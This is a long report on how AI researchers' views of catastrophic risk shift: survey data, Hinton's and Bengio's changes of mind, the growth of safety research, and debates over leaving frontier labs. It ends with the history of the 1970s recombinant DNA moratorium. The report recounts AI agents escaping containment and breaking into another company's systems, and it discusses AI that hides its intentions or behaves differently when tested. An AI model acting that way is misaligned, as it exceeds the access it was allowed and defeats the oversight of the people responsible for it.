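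Rosenberg and colleagues trace these dates to broader outlooks. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinctions of large animals on most continents after humans arrived. Few of the sceptics were ML researchers, and the team chose all participants for their strong disagreement, so typical researchers might be easier to persuade.

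Learning whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030 would be among the most informative things for both groups. The team thinks this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared. If so, a few respected people changing their views could have more effect than another eight weeks of debate with opponents.

### An evening at Harvard

A shorter event produced larger changes in a very different audience. In March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then spent 35 minutes drawing out the argument and raising objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89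 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much they already knew of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

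The newcomers probably moved more because the arguments were new to them. A lower starting point doesn't explain the difference, since the four groups had given similar estimates beforehand. The "experts" had rated their own familiarity with the arguments, and only two of them changed their answers, so their apparent shift in the other direction means little.

Only eight of the 89 people in this self-selected audience were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. The survey also told respondents to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Some people may have given a higher number out of politeness to the speaker, and there was no follow-up survey. Still, Gates's interviews and the Harvard survey both suggest that a first serious encounter with the arguments can shift people's views, though most ML researchers at frontier labs had that encounter long ago.

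### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

The most famous changes of mind among ML researchers followed new AI models. Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times in May 2023 that he had expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or even longer to become smarter than people, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." He had been impressed that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny.

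Hinton also had a theoretical reason to think superhuman AI was much closer than he had assumed. For decades he had believed that artificial neural networks would improve as they became more like the brain. But large language models have far fewer connections than a brain and yet store far more facts than any one person knows, so he concluded that their way of learning might be better than ours. Thousands of copies of a model can also train on different data and then pool what they have learned, which people cannot do.

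Yoshua Bengio also revised his timeline, telling the US Senate in July 2023 that he and other researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away but now believed it might come within a few years or decades. He had long known the arguments about loss of control but had not changed the direction of his work. In an essay the following month on the psychology of AI researchers, he wrote that the arguments had been hard to accept because people want to believe their work is good for the world, and it is painful to consider that a whole career may have contributed to something destructive. He has since said that worry about his children and grandson did more than reasoning to overcome that resistance.

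If this account is right, a researcher can understand an argument and still not take it seriously until an event makes it feel real. That would help explain why eight weeks of careful debate changed so few minds. However, people worried about AI risk could apply this explanation to anyone who disagrees with them. A researcher who has publicly warned of extinction could also show the same kind of resistance, because it would be embarrassing to conclude that the danger was small.

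Hinton and Bengio were recalling their reasoning from memory, after they had become the best-known examples of a change of mind. Yann LeCun had access to the same models in 2023 and was not alarmed, so the models were not enough by themselves to cause alarm. The difference may lie in what each man already believed about language models. LeCun thought that systems trained mainly on text lacked a proper understanding of the physical world and could not plan. Someone with that view could see ChatGPT as an impressive product but a poor guide to how dangerous AI would become.

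### What changed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development as a result. By early September the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Two days after that announcement, it revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics.

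The proof came much sooner than most experts expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040, which is about 4% a year if spread evenly.

Accounts as personal as Hinton's and Bengio's are hard to find for these events. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He added that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd "once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", which is close to Bengio's distinction between knowing an argument and feeling it. But Pachocki did not say what he had believed a year earlier, and Axios, not Pachocki, connected such fears to the break-in. Hinton said in October that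 many frontier researchers had only recently come to expect an intelligence explosion. His account is second-hand, though he is well placed to know.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides better evidence about how experts revise their predictions. Its experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, they predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' average from 7.50 to 7.89.

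These changes are modest given how quickly AI improved over the nine months. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, but one level separates credit cards from electricity, so some of them had still revised their views considerably. The question was also about importance, not danger, and the panel answered it before the break-in and the proof.

A few weeks later, the panel considered catastrophic risk more directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Rapid progress meant AI that could match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks.

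Suppose an expert holds both of those estimates and considers only the two scenarios. If the expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the overall risk is 3.6%. A summer of mathematical proofs might persuade the expert to raise that chance to 60%, which would bring the risk to 6.8%. Evidence about speed alone could not bring it above 10%. That would take evidence about whether people can control such systems, such as the Hugging Face incident.

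The AI's break-in to another company's systems is also close to what the sceptics of 2023 had asked for, a real demonstration instead of a theoretical argument. But it doesn't show that an AI can sustain itself and resist being shut down, which was the question their view depended on. Nobody has published new estimates from those 11 people. The institute could ask the panel the same questions again and use the May and June answers as a baseline to measure how much individual experts' views of catastrophe changed over the summer.

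### Why the same evidence leaves some people unmoved

Two researchers can agree about what an event means and still react very differently because they started with different estimates of the risk. Suppose both think that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, implies that each should triple their odds of catastrophe. A researcher who started at 20% would then move to about 43%, while one who started at 0.1% would move only to 0.3%, and colleagues would think the event had not affected that researcher's view.

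Being wrong about AI progress doesn't necessarily make people rethink the danger either. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that across 38 questions with known answers, on AI and other subjects, participants' accuracy had almost no relationship to their views of long-term risk. The more worried participants were not better forecasters overall, but the experts, who were more worried than the superforecasters, did better on four measures of AI progress. They had given the actual results an average probability of 25%, compared with the superforecasters' 10%.

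Some researchers are unmoved because they still expect powerful AI to be decades away. In the spring of 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and thought that, if so, this would most likely happen around 2050. The panel's demanding definition required AGI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 can be impressed by a proof and still think there is plenty of time to make AI safe. The results of the following summer have weakened this position more than any other, though they don't show how soon AI will master every occupation.

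Other sceptics accept short timelines but trust people to correct mistakes as they go. LeCun has compared AI to the jet engine, which engineers made extremely reliable by studying failures and improving the design. Nobody could have proved jet travel safe before there were jets. LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that designers will choose their systems' goals. Some forecasters questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute similarly predicted that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

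The Hugging Face incident supports both the view that people will correct AI failures as they occur and the opposite view. The agents did damage, people found out, and OpenAI paused some of its work. But the agents had escaped despite the precautions of a company with strong reasons to contain them. Correction works when failures are visible and people survive to learn from them. The worried researchers' central claim is that a sufficiently capable system could hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it, and a record of small, visible failures can't refute that.

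People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The sceptics in the 2023 project distrusted theoretical arguments that had many steps, with good reason. If a path to catastrophe needs five things to go wrong, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole path has only a 17% chance, even though every step seems likely. Forecasters who start from how often similar things have happened will find no case of a technology wiping out humanity.

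Concerned researchers reply that there may be several paths to disaster, and that 17% would be intolerable anyway. Yudkowsky made the underlying point in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes that few cars will cross and a cautious engineer assumes that heavy trucks will. Sceptics who demand strong evidence before predicting extinction are cautious like the accountant, while concerned researchers want AI developers to be cautious like the engineer. Several sceptics in the project partly agreed. One called a 1% risk high, and another said that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies.

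The sceptical position that best fits the events of 2026 allows for fast AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe AI as transformative, expect it to keep improving fast, and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do, and they don't assume that automated research leads to superintelligence.

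One reason given is a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. A computer can verify a proof, so a model can train on millions of problems and learn from every failure. No such test exists for running a hospital or judging which research question matters. On this view, a researcher astonished by AI's results in mathematics has learned much less about how it will perform on open-ended tasks.

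Kapoor and Narayanan add to the case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* by distinguishing what a system can do from the power it has. Even a highly capable model can't move money or operate a power station until somebody connects it, and banks, regulators and insurers have reasons to be slow about that. They propose resilience, meaning defences that limit harm from AI whether the cause is a criminal, an accident or a misaligned system. Such defences would be useful even if alignment research failed, and in the 2026 article the three researchers call them the most neglected form of protection.

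This argument is much harder to dismiss than the claim that AI can't do mathematics, because no benchmark result or proof contradicts it. Its weak point is the assumption that AI gets power only when institutions hand it over. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without Hugging Face's permission. And if competition pushes companies to let AI agents run their research and software with little supervision, institutions that are supposed to slow AI down may speed it up.

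## Does concern lead researchers to value or do safety work?

Most ML researchers say society should give safety research a higher priority, but only a small minority do any themselves. Fear of catastrophe is one reason researchers support safety work or take it up, but many support it for other reasons, and many who are worried never take it up.

### Support for safety research

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. Grace and colleagues report that 49% of respondents wanted more priority in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. About a third wanted "much more" in each of the later rounds, more than double the 2016 share, according to AI Impacts. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but a 19-point gap between samples of that size would very rarely arise by chance. The two-point rise in 2023 could easily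 be chance.

Most of the increase probably came well before ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues asked conference authors a similar question in 2019, and about two-thirds already wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys were noticeably less worried about an extremely bad outcome in 2023 than in 2022, but support for safety research stayed about the same. The respondents were different people each time, but if fear of extinction were the main reason for that support, it should still have fallen at least a little.

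The definition of safety research helps explain why it didn't. AI Impacts told respondents to include any AI research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at making them more capable. Its examples ranged from making models easier to interpret to studying long-term existential risks. Zhang's team used a similarly broad definition. A researcher who thinks the idea of AI causing extinction is absurd, but worries about medical software that fails without warning, could sincerely answer "much more".

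Respondents also didn't have to say what society should spend less on. And because the question is about a change from the current level, the same answer can imply a different amount of research in different years. Someone who wanted twice as much safety research in 2016, and thought by 2023 that it had doubled, should have switched to "about the same". Safety research grew over that period, so steady support suggests that researchers wanted a higher level of it in 2023 than in 2016.

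AI Impacts also asked some respondents specifically about the alignment problem, using Stuart Russell's summary of it. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and about 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. A researcher could consistently think that alignment is important but too difficult or premature to be worth working on for the next three years. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, though the advances of 2026 may have changed some of those views.

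Few researchers are hostile to safety work. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that it often slows important progress and wastes time. Industry staff rejected that statement most firmly, averaging 1.9 on the five-point scale, compared with 2.1 among safety researchers and 2.3 among academics. Industry staff were also the most likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. The samples were so small that the order of the groups could be due to chance. But engineers have a reason to value safety work even if they don't fear a catastrophe, because customers don't want products that misbehave.

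### How much safety work researchers do

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading ML conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into four classes, including AI safety. The table shows the results alongside the survey answers.

| Year | Wanted more priority for safety research | Safety papers at the three conferences |
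|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49% | Not counted |
| 2019 | About two-thirds | 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) |
| 2022 | 68% | 48 of 4,998 (1.0%) |
| 2023 | 70% | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | No published result | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | No published result | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | No published result | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%), before NeurIPS |

Researchers had wanted more safety research for years before they produced much of it. The share of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, although support for safety research had barely changed in the previous survey round. ChatGPT and similar models are a likelier cause of the increase than growing support, because they gave thousands of academics a new kind of system to study, with faults that were easy to find.

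But the two columns measure different things. The conference analysis puts fairness in one class separate from safety, and truthfulness and reliability in another, while AI Impacts' definition of safety would include much of both. Roytburg and Miller counted ethics papers as well as safety papers, and together these made up 6.3% of their conference sample for 2020 to 2025. Over the same years, the narrower definition gives 3.2% at the three conferences. Many more safety papers appear elsewhere. In *AI safety*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counted 11,829 English-language safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024 and 6,772 with Chinese authors. American output grew by 66% over that period and Chinese output by 365%.

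Many conference papers classed as safety research have little direct connection to catastrophe. Of the 2,328 in the analysis, 657 were about interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and 457 were about training models to behave as intended. Only 34 were about models that scheme or deceive, and nine were about control, or ways to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its developers.

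Counts of people give smaller numbers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. Stephen McAleese made an informed guess for each organisation, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One reader suggested that the true number might be 50–100% higher, because McAleese's revisions of earlier figures had all been upward. Even double the technical estimate, 1,200 researchers, would be few compared with the more than 18,000 recent authors whom AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey.

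The frontier labs employ more safety staff than McAleese's figures suggest if "safety" is defined more loosely. *Safety's rounding error* summarises a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, who counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI. The 3.4% doesn't distinguish between testing models for weaknesses, moderating content and studying alignment, which are very different jobs.

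The labs' publications are another rough guide to how much safety work they do. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, from January 2026, found that safety's share of published research was rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. Anthropic was not necessarily doing less safety research, since it may just have started publishing more about its products.

Dedicated safety funders pay for only a small part of the safety work that reaches conferences. In the conference analysis, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, about one in 20, and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten. Ordinary university and company budgets presumably paid for most of the rest.

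### What stops worried researchers

There are few full-time jobs in safety research. Suppose 70% of the 18,459 authors AI Impacts reached in 2023 wanted more safety research, and one in ten of those wanted to do it for a living. About 1,300 people would then be applying to a field with roughly 600 technical jobs, nearly all of them filled.

A small field also has few supervisors. A doctoral student who wants to study deceptive models needs an adviser who can tell a good experiment from a bad one, and most ML departments have trained few such people. Fellowships help by matching newcomers with experienced safety researchers. One fellowship, MATS, led 48 of the papers in the conference analysis, more than any other organisation. But mentoring takes time that senior researchers could spend on research.

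An established professor can change topic without finding a new job or supervisor. Doubts about scientific rigour are probably a bigger obstacle for professors, since many ML researchers find the case for catastrophic risk too speculative. Interpretability and robustness offer problems with measurable results, and they dominate the conference papers. In eight years there were nine papers on control and five on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make flawed to study them. Reviewers may have rejected work on these topics, but safety researchers also publish much of it as reports and blog posts without submitting it to a conference. Either way, a student who needs conference papers to get hired has a reason to avoid these topics.

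Low prestige can discourage people from doing safety work even when they have the skills and access for it. If labs admire model builders most, as the Palisade testimonials suggest, an ambitious engineer could be concerned about catastrophic risk and still choose to join a model-building team.

Researchers outside the labs can study models that companies have published, but they can't study an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. This matters most for questions about the newest models, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Researchers at the labs can face limits too. According to the January 2026 analysis, safety researchers at DeepMind said it was getting harder to obtain resources or permission to publish.

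Finally, some worried researchers think nothing they do will make a difference. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a similar dilemma among safety researchers at AI companies, who believe that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place.

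That belief is a better reason for staying in a job than for avoiding safety work. A rich lab can replace an engineer who leaves, so leaving matters only as much as the difference between the two engineers. But in safety research, a field with 600 people and a shortage of supervisors, a capable newcomer may well do research that nobody else would have done.

### Why unconcerned researchers do safety work

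Most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The conference analysis checked 954 safety papers from 2026 and found that only 150 had links to a listed safety organisation, fellowship, funder or major lab. It may have missed about a tenth of such links, but that would barely change the proportion. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers grew more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's estimates of full-time technical staff only doubled.

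Nobody asked these authors how worried they were, but their topics suggest many reasons other than fear for doing the work. From 2020 to 2022 the largest area was adversarial robustness. In a typical problem, a change too small for a person to see in an image can make a program mistake a panda for a gibbon. This is an interesting puzzle that also matters to anyone who uses image recognition for security. Interpretability attracts people who are curious about how neural networks work. Companies will pay for research on making models follow instructions because such models are easier to sell.

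A researcher can also choose to work on safety because the field is growing quickly and has many unsolved problems, which makes it a good place to publish. Growth in the number of safety papers is therefore weak evidence that researchers are becoming more worried. It is better evidence that safety has become a normal part of machine learning, which may reduce catastrophic risk whether or not the people doing the work are worried about it.

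### Should worried researchers leave the labs?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio appealed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He acknowledged that lab employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, and said he wasn't judging those who stay. But he argued that the labs' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of getting the next model ready to sell.

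Bengio rejected the two usual arguments for racing, that the United States must beat China and that each company must beat its less responsible rivals. In his view, no country or company is ready to build such systems safely, and governments won't regulate them in time. He suggested that people could instead join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His suggestion calls for some caution because he was recruiting for his own organisation, but he was also offering worried employees another place to work.

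Some former employees of Anthropic support parts of his argument from experience. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, accepts that the company's founders were sincere and that it attracts altruistic people. But Zarkesh argues that anyone who believes Anthropic will do more good than its competitors has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so finds it easier to compromise on safety whenever caution would mean losing the lead. Zarkesh says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing forward as desirable.

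The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the case for joining a lab almost a year before Bengio's appeal. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives at least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's future and says that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Carlsmith still took a job at Anthropic, to help decide what character and values its Claude models should have.

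The argument is that frontier companies can do some useful things that outsiders can't, or can't do as well. They can set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of it, and support regulation. Carlsmith judged that these benefits outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the race, though with less confidence than he would have liked. He added that one person's work can do good even inside a company that does harm overall. If governments did slow AI down, someone would still have to use the extra time to learn how to make it safe.

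Carlsmith and Zarkesh disagree less than their choices suggest. Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would. Holden Karnofsky, in an interview quoted in the comments on Carlsmith's post, said that whether dropping out would help depends on whether the world took it as a serious warning or rivals laughed and carried on.

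The case for leaving is strongest for people whose main job is to make models more capable. Coxon worked on pretraining, and Zarkesh started out training models to use computers. Their departure slows the race a little if they are hard to replace, and makes no difference to safety otherwise. If someone who tests unreleased models for deception leaves, the work could go undone or pass to someone less worried. If many of the most concerned people left, the labs' decisions would also fall to colleagues who see less danger.

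Benton took a middle course, leaving Anthropic's safety team for the evaluation group METR. Benton made the move out of concern that a company could lose control of its models without the public knowing, and that politicians won't act on a danger they can't see. Outside evaluators don't depend on a lab for their salaries, but they can examine only what the lab agrees to show them. Benton therefore wants companies to disclose more about their progress, report accidents and near-misses, and submit to independent assessment.

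Outsiders could more easily judge whether worried employees should stay if they could see how much influence those employees have. In late September OpenAI said it had held back a model more powerful than the ones it had just released, according to The Jerusalem Post. If safety staff persuaded the company to do this, that is a good argument for staying, but executives might equally have decided it themselves to avoid another public accident.

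### Two objections to safety work at the labs

Some critics think safety research can make the danger worse by speeding up AI progress. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings to produce answers they prefer. Paul Christiano and others developed it partly as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT pleasant and useful enough to attract millions of users. AI Impacts' definition of safety research would include such work, because the definition is based on the main purpose of the research, not its effects.

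Defenders reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to invent something similar, so safety researchers brought it forward by only a short time. Safety researchers can also choose topics with little commercial value, such as tests for dangerous abilities. Whether a method that both reduces risk and speeds up AI is worth developing depends on how useful the lost time would have been. Suppose a method cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points but makes superhuman AI arrive six months sooner. If an extra year of preparation would have cut the risk by one point, losing six months adds back half a point, and the method is worth developing. If an extra year would have cut the risk by six points, losing six months adds back three, and the method does more harm than good.

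The other objection is that respected safety researchers make a company look more responsible than it is. The day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at Nasdaq that its "safety-first" culture set it apart. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety because one of them has shown that careful development can succeed commercially.

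Carlsmith answered this objection by stating publicly how far he disagreed with Anthropic, his new employer. He arranged to need the company's approval only for writing about his own work there, and said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as freely as he wanted. He also accepted shares in the company, at least at first, while admitting that they could bias his judgement. One Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought friends, status and the wish not to offend colleagues biased people much more than shares did.

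Public disagreement answers the objection well for people who read it, but most investors and politicians will know only that someone well known for worrying about AI risk works at Anthropic. The employees who endorsed Coxon's warning in September reached far more people without resigning. This weakens the objection, as long as labs continue to let their staff contradict them in public.

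## Why did biologists pause recombinant DNA research, and why did their concern fade?

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, including some of their own, because the results might spread disease. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists all observed the pause. Less than five years later, the group's leader urged a senator not to regulate the research at all.

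Letters, votes and tape recordings from the controversy let historians follow individual scientists' views for years, which most surveys of AI researchers can't do.

### Cutting and joining genes

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. They cut the pieces with restriction enzymes, which Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* compares to molecular scissors, and seal the joins with another enzyme, ligase. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, and Ronald Davis, a new professor there, found that one restriction enzyme leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it will readily join. This lets a researcher attach a gene from a frog or a virus to a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the ring into the bacterium *E. coli*. When the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene too. Biologists wanted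 these copies so they could study how genes work, and some foresaw bacteria that would make insulin.

Biologists were afraid mainly because the experiments used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a researcher swallowed a few *E. coli* carrying a gene from a cancer virus, or one for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, the bacteria might multiply and spread the gene to other people. Nobody had seen this happen or knew how likely it was.

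### The first people to worry

Mertz worked for Paul Berg, a biochemist who studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971, on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, she described a plan to grow SV40 genes in *E. coli*. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first, but consulted other scientists and suspended the work that winter.

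Mertz's reasons for stopping went beyond safety. At MIT she had taken a course in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed eugenic and military uses of genetic engineering, and she thought society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery benefited it. She later joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid but destroyed the result instead of putting it into bacteria.

In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss tumour viruses. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that they found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, without any apparent change in cancer rates. One participant recalled feeling less concerned afterwards. But even people who agreed on the evidence could disagree about what risk was acceptable.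 Francis Black of Yale University said that the benefit of controlling cancer might far outweigh five or ten deaths. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and director of Cold Spring Harbor, replied that those who died could easily be people who had no part in the research.

Concern about recombinant DNA itself spread that June, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to hold a discussion of the hazards. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and *Science* published Singer and Söll's letter in September.

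Junior scientists raised many of these early alarms. Yi says younger scientists at the Gordon Conference asked broad social questions, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) credits graduate students there with requesting the letter. They had less invested in the technique but also less power to stop anyone from using it. Pollack's phone call mattered because Berg, a senior professor, acted on it.

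While Berg's group held back out of caution, Boyer and Cohen, who worked with bacterial plasmids instead of tumour viruses, took the lead. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, joined them to clone frog DNA in bacteria and told Berg only afterwards. Berg was upset because his group had lost its claim to be first. That loss was a practical reason to ask everyone to pause together.

### The moratorium

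The National Academy of Sciences put Berg in charge of its response, and he gathered a small group at MIT on 17 April 1974. Berg remembered one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. On 26 July, Berg, Zinder, Watson, Boyer, Cohen and six others published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

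- making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins;
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

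Some European scientists suspected that the moratorium was a trick. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled a colleague's complaint that the Americans had created a "closed shop", in which they would go on exploring the technique while keeping others out. The suspicion was understandable, since the signatories included the technique's inventors, Boyer and Cohen. But both men worked on antibiotic resistance in plasmids, so the first restriction applied to their own field.

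Commercial interests were already present. In November 1974, four months after the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's technique. Its licensing manager had persuaded a hesitant Cohen that Stanford should not leave the profits to private industry. Morrow refused to sign away his claim to be a co-inventor. Berg feared that news of the patent would disrupt the discussion of safety, and few participants at the international meeting knew about the application. Stanford suggested it could use its patent rights to prevent misuse, though its licensing manager admitted the main safeguard was scientists' restraint.

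Two plasmid experts reacted to the letter in opposite ways. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, wished the letter had been less pompous. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, stopped his own experiments of the first type and argued for tighter restrictions in a 16-page memorandum that he sent to hundreds of colleagues.

### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people, including some 60 from outside the United States, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the guests. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of people from discussion. The organisers had considered inviting Signer, Mertz's former teacher, but decided against it after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research.

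Panels of specialists had drafted safety rules for different kinds of experiment. The plasmid panel recommended strict, elaborate controls on plasmids, even though self-interest would lead a panel to go easy on its own field. The virus panel did go easier, proposing existing moderate-risk precautions for most work.

Anderson then asked which members of the plasmid panel had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted sheepishly that they probably had too little. Fredrickson notes that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in this. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, reported finding in experiments that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

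In this dispute, some specialists in disease were therefore calmer than the people developing the technology, the reverse of what surveys found for nuclear waste and nanotechnology. But a scientist's field did not reliably predict their level of concern. Curtiss and Stanley Falkow, who both knew bacteria well, were among the cautious. The most persistent dissenter was Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who wanted researchers to wait for safer plasmids and viruses before copying animal-virus DNA in them. Lewis had earlier hesitated to share some hybrid viruses because he thought they might be dangerous, and in 1971 Watson had listed ways to force him to share them.

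On the second day Watson called for an end to the moratorium without the kind of restrictions the plasmid panel wanted. Singer immediately asked what had changed in the past six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, suggested resuming research with bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes the aim as mutated *E. coli* that could live only in a test tube.

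Lawyers addressed the scientists on the third evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, told them they might be sued over accidents and suggested that even the US secretary of labor might have final authority over the rules. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year, writes that the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks" and show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers worked through the night on a statement. It allowed most research to resume, with precautions based on the estimated danger, but kept some experiments off limits.

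Only four or five people voted against the statement the next day, including Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics. The vote was a poor measure of how worried the participants were, because they voted by a public show of hands minutes before the meeting had to end. They had also spent the previous evening hearing warnings about what outsiders might do if they failed to agree. Cohen objected partly because he hadn't seen the final wording.

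### From the laboratory to the city council

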